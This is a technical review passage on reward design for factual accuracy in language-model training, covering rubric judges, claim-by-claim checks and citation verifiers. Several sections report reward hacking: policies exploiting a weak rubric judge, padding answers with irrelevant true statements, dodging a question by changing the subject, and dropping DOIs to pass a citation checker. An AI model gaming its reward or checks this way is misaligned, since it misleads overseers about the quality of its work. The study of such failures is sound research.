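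These findings are largely untested on factual questions, where there is a reason to expect training to tolerate fewer wrong rewards. Mathematical problems share methods, so correct rewards on many problems can outweigh wrong ones on a few. Facts share much less, so if the verifier keeps wrongly rewarding 1820 as George Eliot's year of birth, correct rewards for questions about other novelists will do little to fix the error. Researchers could test this directly with the design of Egashira and colleagues, using factual questions whose answers are certain and a planted fault such as accepting any year within a decade of the right one.

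## What rules can check in an open-ended answer

Checking only the final answer leaves the rest of the response untested. Suppose the question is "Who was born first, Charles Dickens or the author of *Middlemarch*?" A response says that Charlotte Brontë wrote *Middlemarch*, and that she was born in 1816 and Dickens in 1812. It correctly concludes that Dickens was born first and earns the full reward, so the update can also reinforce the false claim that Brontë wrote the novel. A biography or a medical explanation is made up of factual claims like these, with no separate final answer to check.

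### Whether reasoning models state more falsehoods

Li and Ng (2025) argue in *The Hallucination Dilemma* that training on final answers makes models less truthful. They compared ordinary models with reasoning models on three tests. In TruthfulQA and the Chinese-language HalluQA, the model writes an answer and another language model judges whether it is truthful. In HaluEval-QA, the model must choose the correct answer from two candidates. The table gives the percentage of truthful or correct answers for each ordinary model, then for its reasoning counterpart.

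| Models | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 53.0 → 45.2 | 70.6 → 51.8 | 59.1 → 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 36.7 → 6.9 | 38.4 → 11.6 | 32.0 → 3.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26.4 → 8.8 | 36.7 → 14.6 | 12.2 → 4.6 |
| GPT-4o, o1 | 59.0 → 62.4 | 62.6 → 70.2 | 53.1 → 56.0 |

The largest drops are weak evidence about reinforcement learning because they come from the two "Distill" models, which DeepSeek made by supervised training on R1's responses. Those models' HaluEval-QA scores are also far below the 50% that random picking would give, so many of their responses probably contained no usable choice. DeepSeek's own pair is better evidence. OpenAI's pair shows the opposite, but those two models may differ in more than their reasoning training.

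Li and Ng also read 200 HaluEval-QA responses in which R1 was wrong and V3 was right. Most of the errors began with a false step in the reasoning. A final-answer check would have rejected all 200, so the sample doesn't show how often a right answer rests on false statements.

They offer three theoretical reasons for the problem. If the policy answers correctly with probability $p$ and earns 1 or 0, the standard deviation of the update is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ times its average, or about ten times at $p = 1\%$, so learning on hard questions is erratic. The policy also has to keep sampling varied answers to find a rewarded one, and many of those are false. Finally, a policy that puts all its probability on a wrong answer never samples the right one, so it gets no signal to change. These arguments explain why a policy may fail to learn a fact, but they explain less well why it would become less truthful,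 since a policy that gets no signal mostly stays as it was.

### A reward for each sentence

Li and Ng's remedy, factuality-aware step-wise policy optimization (FSPO), scores each sentence of the reasoning. The training questions come with relevant Wikipedia passages, and a small language model, HHEM-2.1, compares each sentence with them. A sentence scores 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 if they do neither. For $N$ sentences with scores $f_1, \dots, f_N$, the reward is

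$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j$$

where $R_{\text{answer}}$ is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

GRPO turns these rewards into advantages as usual, and FSPO then changes some signs. In a response with a positive advantage, the tokens of a contradicted sentence get the negative of that advantage. In a response with a negative advantage, the tokens of a supported sentence get a positive one. Here is how that works for four responses to the question about Dickens, assuming that the passages cover only Dickens, Eliot and *Middlemarch*:

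| Reasoning and answer | Sentence scores | Reward | Advantage | Advantage by sentence, after sign changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliot wrote it. Eliot was born in 1819. Dickens was born in 1812. Answer: Dickens | 1, 1, 1 | 2 | +1.59 | +1.59, +1.59, +1.59 |
| Brontë wrote it. Brontë was born in 1816. Dickens was born in 1812. Answer: Dickens | −1, 0, 1 | 1 | +0.12 | −0.12, +0.12, +0.12 |
| Eliot wrote it. Eliot was born in 1819. Dickens was born in 1821. Answer: Eliot (two responses) | 1, 1, −1 | 0.33 | −0.86 | +0.86, +0.86, −0.86 |

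The true sentences about Eliot become more likely even in the responses that end with a wrong answer. But the update pushes against the false claim about Brontë only a seventh as hard as against the false date for Dickens, because the size of the push depends on the whole response's reward. A wrong birth year for Brontë would also score 0, since the passages don't mention her. If all four responses contain the same false reasoning, every advantage is still 0, so FSPO doesn't always correct a policy that keeps giving a wrong answer.

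Li and Ng trained three models on 2,000 questions that require several facts and about 8,000 mathematics problems. Each cell gives the score before and after training.

| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.2 → 58.4 | 48.0 → 83.0 | 39.5 → 52.0 | 35.7 → 75.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7 → 54.0 | 38.4 → 64.7 | 32.0 → 50.0 | 51.6 → 74.7 |
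| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 26.4 → 41.1 | 36.7 → 67.1 | 12.2 → 42.0 | 33.1 → 68.3 |

These gains include any that ordinary GRPO would have achieved with the same data, such as from learning to give an answer in the required format. To measure what FSPO adds, Li and Ng also trained Qwen2.5-7B with a reward for the answer alone, and with the combined reward but no sign changes. FSPO did better than both on HaluEval-QA and MATH-500. Training on more than 2,000 factual questions didn't improve accuracy on HaluEval-QA further, and accuracy on MATH-500 fell with 8,000.

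The three truthfulness tests grade final answers, so they don't show whether the reasoning became more accurate. Li and Ng report higher factuality scores for FSPO's reasoning than for GRPO's reasoning of similar length. But FSPO trains the policy to raise that kind of score, so an independent check of the reasoning sentences would be stronger evidence.

### Key words from a reference text

FSPO needs suitable passages and a model to read them. Code alone is cheaper, but it can test only visible properties of the text. One such property is whether a response mentions what a good answer to the same prompt mentions. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, use this in a method called RLVRR. Before training, GPT-4o-mini lists the key points of a reference text and picks keywords of one or two words for each. During training, a program finds those keywords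 in the policy's response and scores each key point as

$$\frac{\text{length of } \mathrm{LCS}(K_z, K_y)}{\max(|K_z|, |K_y|)}$$

Here $K_z$ is the sequence of keywords in the reference, and $K_y$ is the sequence in the response. The longest common subsequence (LCS) is the longest series of keywords that appears in both in the same order, possibly with other keywords in between. The content reward is the average over the key points. Repeating keywords doesn't raise the reward, because extra matches increase the denominator.

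Suppose the reference is "Mary Ann Evans wrote *Middlemarch* under the pen name George Eliot", with the keywords "Evans", "Middlemarch", "pen name" and "George Eliot". The formula scores these sentences as follows:

| Response | True? | Keywords found | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evans published *Middlemarch* under a pen name, George Eliot. | Yes | All four, in order | 1 |
| Evans did not write *Middlemarch*, and she never used the pen name George Eliot. | No | All four, in order | 1 |
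| George Eliot, who wrote *Middlemarch*, was really called Mary Ann Evans. | Yes | Three, in reverse order | 0.25 |

The false sentence gets full marks because the program ignores "not" and "never". The last sentence is true, but it shares only one keyword in sequence with the reference. If all three were in one GRPO group, the update would make the denial more likely and the last sentence less likely. Jiang and colleagues use up to three references and take the best score for each key point, which would help the last sentence if another reference had a similar word order, but wouldn't lower the false sentence's score. A keyword check therefore shows that a response covers the expected subjects without checking what it says about them.

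RLVRR averages the content reward with a style reward. For this style reward, GPT-4o-mini writes short Python functions that test for measurable properties of the reference, such as its length and formatting, and assigns each function a weight. These tests are exact, but a false biography can have the same length and headings as a true one.

Jiang and colleagues trained models on 10,000 open-ended prompts. The table shows the average over five tests of instruction-following and general response quality.

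| Training of the base model | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| Supervised, 10,000 examples | 26.7 | 36.3 |
| Supervised, 100,000 examples | 30.5 | 38.5 |
| GRPO, learned reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 |
| GRPO, judge with a rubric | 28.3 | 37.2 |
| GRPO, RLVRR | 31.1 | 39.8 |

RLVRR scored highest and added only 0.71% to the computation needed with random rewards. It beat supervised training with ten times as much data by only 0.6 and 1.3 points. None of the five tests is designed to measure factual accuracy in long answers. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, RLVRR raised the scores by 1.1 and 1.5 points. The results support using keywords to guide what a response should cover, which takes little extra computation. They don't establish whether the response's statements become more accurate.

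### Whether a cited paper exists

A citation is easier to check because scholarly databases list most published papers. Goyal, in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, a Stanford student project, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to cite real papers when it answers medical questions. A program extracts each reference and looks it up in the databases CrossRef and OpenAlex. It accepts the reference if it finds a sufficiently similar entry, based mostly on the title. With $V$ accepted references and $F$ rejected ones out of $N$, the reward is

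$$R = \frac{V - 2F}{N} - 0.1\,\frac{k}{|S|}$$

where $k$ of the response's $|S|$ sentences have no citation. A response with no references gets −1.

After 750 training steps, the share of rejected references had fallen from 85.5% to 76.7%. The number of references per answer hardly changed, and results improved on 30 of the 40 test questions. Further training raised the share to 79.7%. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters did better without this training, with 68.5% of its references rejected. The project used a single training run for each setting.

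On a set of 47 known references, the checker rejected about 7.7% of the real ones and accepted no false ones. But it accepted 35 of the 47, so at most 12 were false. A checker that accepted one false reference in five would still reject all 12 about 7% of the time.

Goyal gave answers without references a reward of −1 so that the policy couldn't avoid the penalty by citing nothing, but that value is too high to prevent this. If a share $h$ of the references fails, the main term of the reward is $1 - 3h$, which is below −1 whenever $h$ exceeds two-thirds. An average answer, with 76.7% of its references failing, would still earn more by dropping them all. The policy didn't learn to do this, presumably because it rarely or never sampled an answer without references.

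The model did learn to leave out DOIs, the permanent identifiers of papers. The share of references with a DOI fell from 54% to 14%. The checker rejects a reference whose DOI belongs to a different paper, even if the title is real. Some of the improvement may therefore come from dropping wrong DOIs, which makes a reference more accurate but leaves the reader without a direct link.

The checker also can't determine whether a cited paper is relevant. When one test question asked how cannabidiol affects liver enzymes, the untrained model cited a paper on that subject. The trained model cited better-known papers on cannabidiol for anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia. Goyal attributes this shift to a reward that depends only on whether the cited paper exists. Even a relevant paper may contradict the sentence that cites it, and detecting that requires reading the paper.

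### Comparing facts as a graph

A knowledge graph represents the relation between two things, which keyword and citation checks do not. It stores facts as links between entities, such as an arrow labelled "wrote" from Evans to *Middlemarch*. *Kongzi* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses such graphs to train a model on Chinese history. The system extracts people, places, dates and relations from the model's response, builds a graph, and measures its similarity to a graph that experts have checked. Matching facts raise the reward, while missing entities and wrong or reversed relations lower it.

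This check can find errors that a keyword check misses. "George Eliot wrote under the pen name Mary Ann Evans" contains the right names but reverses the pen-name link. The denial in the keyword example would lack the "wrote" link, if the extraction step handles negation. However, extraction is error-prone, and the reference graph contains only the facts that someone put in it, so the check can't tell whether a statement outside the graph is true or false. Explanations of why something happened are also hard to represent as labelled arrows.

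Yang and colleagues had three language models rate historical accuracy out of 100. Each cell gives the rating after supervised training, then after reinforcement learning.

| Model | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 | Qwen-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kongzi-0.5B | 33.9 → 53.3 | 54.6 → 61.1 | 32.1 → 39.8 |
| Kongzi-7B | 51.0 → 58.5 | 68.4 → 80.5 | 46.6 → 56.4 |

All three judges gave higher ratings after reinforcement learning, but their ratings of the same final 7B model differ by up to 24 points, so the ratings don't measure accuracy on a fixed scale. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the graph from the effect of the rest of the reinforcement learning.

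### How a rubric becomes a reward

Many requirements of a good answer are hard to express as code or a graph. A rubric lists them in ordinary language as criteria for one prompt, and a language model judges whether the response meets each one. Rubrics can also cover reasoning. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes mathematical rubrics that penalise spurious steps a final-answer check would miss.

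Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. GPT-4o wrote the medical ones and o3-mini the scientific ones. For each prompt, the writer saw the question and a reference answer and sorted its criteria into four categories. Gunjal and colleagues then gave essential criteria a weight of 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and "pitfalls", or mistakes to avoid, 0.9. If $c_j$ is 1 when the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, the reward is

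$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

A reward for matching one reference answer is the special case of a rubric with a single criterion.

One of their published rubrics is for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends about 150 because rapid correction is risky. The table applies the rubric to two invented answers. Answer A recommends the full 780 mEq and shows its working, while Answer B recommends 150 mEq and explains why but shows no working.

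| Criterion, shortened | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula (essential) | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq (essential) | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial (important) | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Shows the calculation, then notes the lower dose (important) | 0.7 | Partly | No |
| Uses the patient's data (important) | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Interprets the base deficit, a measure of acidity (optional) | 0.3 | Yes | No |
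| Avoids ignoring the risk of overcorrection (pitfall) | 0.9 | No | Yes |

The weights add up to 5.3. B scores $2.6/5.3 \approx 0.49$. A strict judge rejects A's half-met criterion and gives it $2.0/5.3 \approx 0.38$. A lenient judge accepts the criterion and gives A $2.7/5.3 \approx 0.51$, so A scores higher than B even though it gives five times the recommended dose. Even the strict judge gives A more than a third of the full reward. Under the instructions for writing medical rubrics, a response that misses an essential criterion is invalid, but a weighted sum doesn't enforce this.

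Gunjal and colleagues call this method explicit aggregation. In implicit aggregation, the judge sees the whole list of criteria and gives the response a single score from 1 to 10. The judge can treat a dangerous dose as decisive, but nobody can see how it weighed the criteria. Implicit aggregation gave better results overall.

### Writing rubrics without a reference answer

Gunjal and colleagues tested where rubrics should come from by using GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. They evaluated the model on 1,000 other HealthBench prompts.

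| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's score from 1 to 10, no rubric or reference | 23.9% |
| Judge's score from 1 to 10, comparing with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by o3-mini without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by o3-mini with the reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |

Writing the rubrics without reference answers lowered the score by 3.9 points, leaving almost no advantage over simply showing the judge a reference. A stronger model can recover some of the loss, since rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without references led to a score of 34.2%. Gunjal and colleagues conclude that rubrics need expert guidance, whether from people or from good reference answers. A model that writes rubrics without a reference must recall the required facts itself, so its mistakes can become grading criteria.

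Smaller differences in these experiments are hard to interpret. Seemingly the same set-up, with o3-mini's rubrics and access to references, scored 35.9% in one comparison and 37.2% in another. In the second comparison, removing the category labels raised the score to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls left it unchanged. The experiments therefore provide little evidence that the weights or the negative criteria helped.

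A fixed list of general criteria also did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. One general criterion was that the response contains no factual errors. It doesn't include the facts the judge needs to check this, whereas a prompt-specific criterion like "recommends about 150 mEq" does.

The main weakness of these results is that GPT-4o-mini judged answers both in training and in the final HealthBench tests, so a policy that had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes would also have scored well there. The multiple-choice science test GPQA-Diamond is less exposed to this problem. On that test, training with the best rubric method gave a score 7% higher, in relative terms, than training on the judge's unaided scores.

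### When the judge misapplies a criterion

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures how far a policy exploits such mistakes. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science prompts, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, checked the same responses against the same rubrics, but its verdicts were not used in training.

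Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| | GPT-4o-mini, medical | GPT-4o-mini, science | GPT-OSS-120B, medical | GPT-OSS-120B, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training | 82.9% | 75.8% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
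| Criteria wrongly credited before training | 10.3% | 19.8% | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Exploitation rate during training | 39% → 65% | 63% → 75% | 15–21%, no trend | 19–28%, no trend |

With the weaker judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. The medical policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger judge, the score kept its gains to the end. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed a similar rise in exploitation under GPT-4o-mini.

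The exploitation rate probably overstates how much the policy exploited the judge. A judge that scores a borderline criterion inconsistently creates new credits even if the policy hasn't changed. As real improvements become rarer, these chance credits make up a larger share of the total, so the rate can rise without any exploitation. Chance credits affect a measure in *Rubric Dropout* (2026) less, because it counts all the criteria that the training judge accepts and a stronger judge rejects. The drop on HealthBench is better evidence that training with GPT-4o-mini eventually did harm.

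The panel can also be wrong. On a separate set of responses labelled by medical and science experts, its members scored 79.4 to 81.3 for agreement with the experts (macro-F1, where 100 is perfect). The stronger training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, did about as well, scoring about 80, while GPT-4o-mini scored about 75. Some of the credits the panel rejected may therefore have been deserved.

Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to classify 53,447 cases in which the panel had unanimously rejected a new credit. In 36.0%, the response met only part of a criterion with several parts, as answer A did with the calculation. In 34.6%, the judge credited something that the response only implied or left out. In 29.4%, it accepted a related idea or a general mention of the topic. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of the three types were nearly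 the same. Splitting compound criteria into separate ones might reduce errors of the first type, although the study didn't test this.

Running three large judges throughout training takes a lot of compute, so the researchers also looked for a warning sign that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled responses, and measured how much less probable those responses were under the policy when the prompt left out the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to write responses that meet the rubric without seeing it. In all four runs, the difference reached its minimum within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so it gave no reason to stop early.

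### When the criterion asks for the wrong thing

Even a perfect judge would reward a bad answer if it met the rubric's criteria. A science question in Gunjal and colleagues' data asks how "immulcifiers" affect solubility. The word doesn't exist and is probably a garbled form of "emulsifiers", yet the rubric includes explaining how immulcifiers work as an important criterion. A judge that applies this criterion faithfully rewards a policy for treating the term as real, and may penalise one that points out the mistake.

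More often, each criterion is reasonable but the list leaves something out. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical policy trained with the stronger judge and compared its responses with those of the original model. When the three panel models used the rubrics, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. When the same models judged overall quality without the rubrics, they preferred the original on 78.4%. On a scale from 1 to 7, training changed the ratings as follows:

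| Quality | Change |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

The rubrics' weighting may explain this. Criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that require the judge to verify a claim, or that forbid something, carried only 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of verification and prohibition criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Responses became 2.8 times as long and contained more false claims. For example, if a rubric for a biography of George Eliot requires five of her novels, a response that lists seven titles, two of them by other writers, can still earn full credit.

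The two patterns occurred together, but the researchers didn't retrain with rebalanced rubrics to test the cause. The judgements without rubrics also reflected preferences in the prompt, which asked for separate scores on conciseness and relevance and told the judges to pay special attention to false claims. People might have minded the extra length less, but the fall in factual correctness is hard to dismiss as a matter of taste.

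A better judge reduced this problem but did not solve it. In both subjects, the loss in overall quality with GPT-OSS-120B was less than half the loss with GPT-4o-mini, but the judges without rubrics still preferred the original model. Eliminating the remaining loss requires changing the rubric's criteria. The obvious addition is a heavily weighted criterion that the response makes no false claims, but a judge that sees only the response and the rubric would have to check every claim from memory.

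## Checking a long answer claim by claim

A judge doesn't have to rely on memory if it receives documents along with the answer. Comparing a whole answer, such as a biography, with the documents is difficult, so researchers split it into atomic claims and check each one separately. The answer's factual precision is the share of its claims that the documents support.

### One biography through the pipeline

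Suppose the policy writes this:

> George Eliot, the pen name of Mary Ann Evans, was born in Warwickshire in 1820. She wrote *Middlemarch*, mostly in the mornings. It is one of the finest novels in English, and it appeared in instalments in 1871 and 1872.

Eliot was born in 1819, so the year is wrong. Suppose also that none of the available documents mention what time of day she wrote.

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, define an atomic fact as a short sentence that conveys one piece of information. By that definition, the biography contains eight claims:

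| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| George Eliot was the pen name of Mary Ann Evans | Supported |
| George Eliot was born in Warwickshire | Supported |
| George Eliot was born in 1820 | Contradicted |
| George Eliot wrote *Middlemarch* | Supported |
| George Eliot wrote *Middlemarch* mostly in the mornings | No evidence |
| *Middlemarch* is one of the finest novels in English | Opinion, left out |
| *Middlemarch* appeared in instalments | Supported |
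| *Middlemarch* appeared in 1871 and 1872 | Supported |

The documents support five of the seven factual claims, so the factual precision is about 71%. For a response $y$ with a set of claims $A_y$ and a knowledge source $C$, the formula is

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbf{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

All claims count equally, so getting the year of birth wrong costs as much as naming the wrong author.

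The score depends on how a language model splits the text into claims. If the model also extracts "*Middlemarch* is a novel" and "George Eliot was a writer", the precision rises to 7/9, or 78%. If it keeps the opinion and the judge finds no support for it, the precision falls to 5/8, or 63%. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) reports both problems in SAFE, which Google DeepMind released the same year. SAFE extracted four overlapping claims from one sentence about Longwood House, the first of which was "Longwood House is a place".

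VeriScore, the method Song and colleagues developed, extracts only verifiable claims and keeps details such as dates and places attached to the event. It might therefore treat "George Eliot was born in Warwickshire in 1820" as one claim and reject all of it because the year is wrong. Divided this way, the biography has four claims, two of which pass, so its precision is 50%. Three raters preferred VeriScore's lists of claims in 334 of 360 choices. But they were asked which list had the least unverifiable content, and Song and colleagues had left out SAFE's step for filtering claims by relevance.

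Each claim also has to make sense on its own. "It appeared in instalments" is useless as a search query until "it" is replaced with "*Middlemarch*". FActScore doesn't replace pronouns, so it can produce claims like "His notable film credits include The Game". SAFE rewrites each claim in a separate step to make it stand alone, while VeriScore gives the model that extracts claims up to three sentences before the current one and one after. A rewriting error can make a true statement false. For example, if the biography had just mentioned Charlotte Brontë, "She wrote *Middlemarch*" could become "Charlotte Brontë wrote *Middlemarch*".

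The next source of error is retrieval. FActScore looks for evidence in Wikipedia. SAFE and VeriScore use Google Search, and VeriScore uses the claim itself as the query and collects up to ten results. The relevant document may not be among those retrieved. In one of Min and colleagues' examples, Wikipedia's page on the newspaper *Românul* listed Zamfir Arbore among its staff, but his own page didn't mention this, and the annotators marked the claim as unsupported.

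The judge then compares the claim with the evidence and can miss a small but important difference. Another response in the same study called the baseball player Eric Hacker the league's Pitcher of the Year, but Wikipedia listed him as Pitcher of the Week. Even people sometimes disagree on these verdicts. When three annotators labelled 50 claims for Song and colleagues, all three agreed on 82% of them.

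Min and colleagues report that their automated version estimates a language model's score with an error below 2%. That score is an average over many biographies, so wrong acceptances and wrong rejections partly cancel out. A reward is calculated for a single response, so its error can be much larger.

### From measuring models to training them

Researchers first used these methods to compare models. When Min and colleagues had people evaluate biographies, ChatGPT had a factual precision of 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, had 71.5%. ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. All the models they evaluated made more errors later in a response, a pattern that short answers would not show.

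Precision alone can't distinguish a full biography from a single safe sentence. SAFE and VeriScore therefore combine it with a form of recall. If a response has $S$ supported claims and precision $P$, and $K$ is the number of claims expected of a good answer, then

$$R_K = \min\!\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right)$$

The combined score, $F_1@K$, is the harmonic mean of $P$ and $R_K$. With $K = 20$, a response with 9 supported claims out of 9 scores 0.62, and one with 18 out of 20 scores 0.90. VeriScore sets $K$ to the median number of claims the tested models make in each subject area, so the target depends on which models the researchers include. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as its main metric, with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

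Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, turned the measurement into training data. They sampled ten biographies of each person from a Llama model, scored them with FActScore, and formed pairs in which the more precise biography was the preferred one. Ten biographies give up to 45 pairs. They then trained on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimises

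$$-\ln \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,d(y_w) - d(y_l)\,]\big)$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\sigma$ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The quantity $d(y)$ is the policy's log-probability for a response minus the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets how much this difference counts. The loss falls as the policy favors the preferred response over the other one more strongly than the reference model does. Compared with Llama-2-chat, the 7-billion-parameter model trained this way had a 58% lower error rate on biographies and a 40% lower rate on medical questions. Training and testing both used FActScore's procedure, so the test would miss the same kinds of errors that the training missed.

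Tian and colleagues also tried a version that needs no documents. It turns each claim into a question and has a language model answer it 20 times. The claim's score is the share of answers that match the most common one. If 17 of 20 answers to "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" are "the cello", the score is 0.85. As they describe it, the score measures how consistently the model answers and doesn't depend on whether the most common answer agrees with the claim, so a claim that he plays the flute would also score 0.85. Training on these scores reduced errors, but only the FActScore version both increased the number of correct statements and reduced the number of incorrect ones.

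A preferred biography can still contain false claims, and plain DPO makes those more likely along with the true ones. *Mask-DPO* (2025) prevents this by training only on the correct content of the preferred response and the incorrect content of the rejected one.

### Adding detail and relevance to the reward

DPO can use a slow check because researchers score every response before training starts. GRPO samples new responses at each step, and each one needs a score before the update. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) made VeriScore fast enough for GRPO in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a Meta study that first appeared in 2025 and was revised in July 2026.

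The original VeriScore program works through a response mostly one step at a time and takes about two minutes. A faster version extracts claims from all the sentences at once, runs the searches in parallel and then judges all the claims together. It takes less than five seconds per response on average, with eight copies of a 70-billion-parameter model running on 32 GPUs.

The researchers also had to stop the policy from exploiting the score. A response with one correct fact has the same perfect precision as a response with 50, but is much easier to produce. The policy can also change the subject. In an early experiment, it was asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" It replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work weren't readily available, then offered information on immigration law and listed many correct facts about it.

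Their reward therefore has three terms:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbf{1}[\text{preferred}]$$

$F$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ is the total number of claims. The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The second rewards detail, and the logarithm makes each further claim worth less than the one before. The third adds $\mu$ if a judge prefers the response to one from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model before this training. The judge is also Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A response in the wrong format gets −1.

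Compare a response with 9 supported claims out of 9 and one with 18 out of 20, leaving out the preference term:

$$R_{\text{short}} = \tfrac{9}{10} + \lambda \ln 10 \approx 0.900 + 2.303\lambda$$

$$R_{\text{long}} = \tfrac{18}{21} + \lambda \ln 19 \approx 0.857 + 2.944\lambda$$

The longer response gets the higher reward once $\lambda$ exceeds $0.0429/0.642$, or about 0.07. In their main model, however, $\lambda$ was 0, which switched off the detail term, so the shorter response would win by 0.043 before the preference term was added. The preference term could reverse this, since its weight $\mu$ was 0.1. They tried $\lambda = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 0.1$ only in separate comparisons, and only 0.1 favours the longer response without the preference term.

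The table averages the results over six sets of questions that call for long answers. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the response over the original model's.

| Reward | $\lambda$ | $\mu$ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision only | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
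| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and preference | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Training on precision alone raised the number of supported claims from 23.5 to 30.0, so it did not shorten the answers here. The 1 in the denominator may have helped prevent shortening, since it limits a response with a single true claim to a score of 0.5. Evidence for shortening comes from earlier studies and from the supervised stage before GRPO. In that stage, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained the model on the most precise of ten responses to each question, and the average number of supported claims fell to 17.5.

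The table gives clearer evidence of irrelevant content. Adding the detail term to the precision term raised both precision and detail, but GPT-4o rated the responses lower. The researchers found that the policy had padded its answers with true but general statements that had little to do with the question. Adding the preference term mostly fixed this. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the padding partly returned, and responses contained 17.0 unsupported claims on average instead of 10.8, although precision was only about a point lower.

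### Results on six benchmarks

The headline results are a fall of 23.1 percentage points in the share of unsupported claims and a 23% rise in the number of supported ones. These are for the main model:

| Test | Precision before | Precision after | Supported claims before | Supported claims after | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 60.0% | 79.4% | 36.8 | 37.2 | 65.2% |
| FAVA | 48.3% | 70.3% | 30.7 | 30.8 | 51.3% |
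| AlpacaFact | 60.2% | 79.7% | 30.7 | 36.9 | 50.4% |
| Biography | 25.9% | 47.1% | 10.3 | 14.8 | 59.8% |
| Factory-Hard | 22.2% | 54.8% | 7.8 | 20.2 | 47.1% |
| FactBench-Hard | 53.3% | 77.1% | 28.3 | 34.3 | 52.8% |

Precision rose by at least 19 points on every test. Detail increased less evenly, with almost no gain on LongFact and FAVA and about 40% of the total gain on Factory-Hard. (The original model's six figures for supported claims average 24.1, not the reported 23.5, which would make the increase about 20%.) After training, more than half of the claims in the biographies still lacked support.

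DPO reached nearly the same average precision, 67.8%, but GPT-4o preferred its responses only 37.8% of the time. The researchers credit both their reward and training on fresh responses. The reward seems to matter more. They chose the DPO pairs by precision alone, and GRPO with a precision-only reward raised the preference rate to 43.5%. Adding the preference term raised it another 10.9 points.

VeriScore provided both the reward and the final measurement. The researchers used different models for extraction and judging in each, which makes it less likely that the policy learned the quirks of one judge. Errors built into the method would still affect both the reward and the measurement. Because of the cost, the researchers did not have people check the results.

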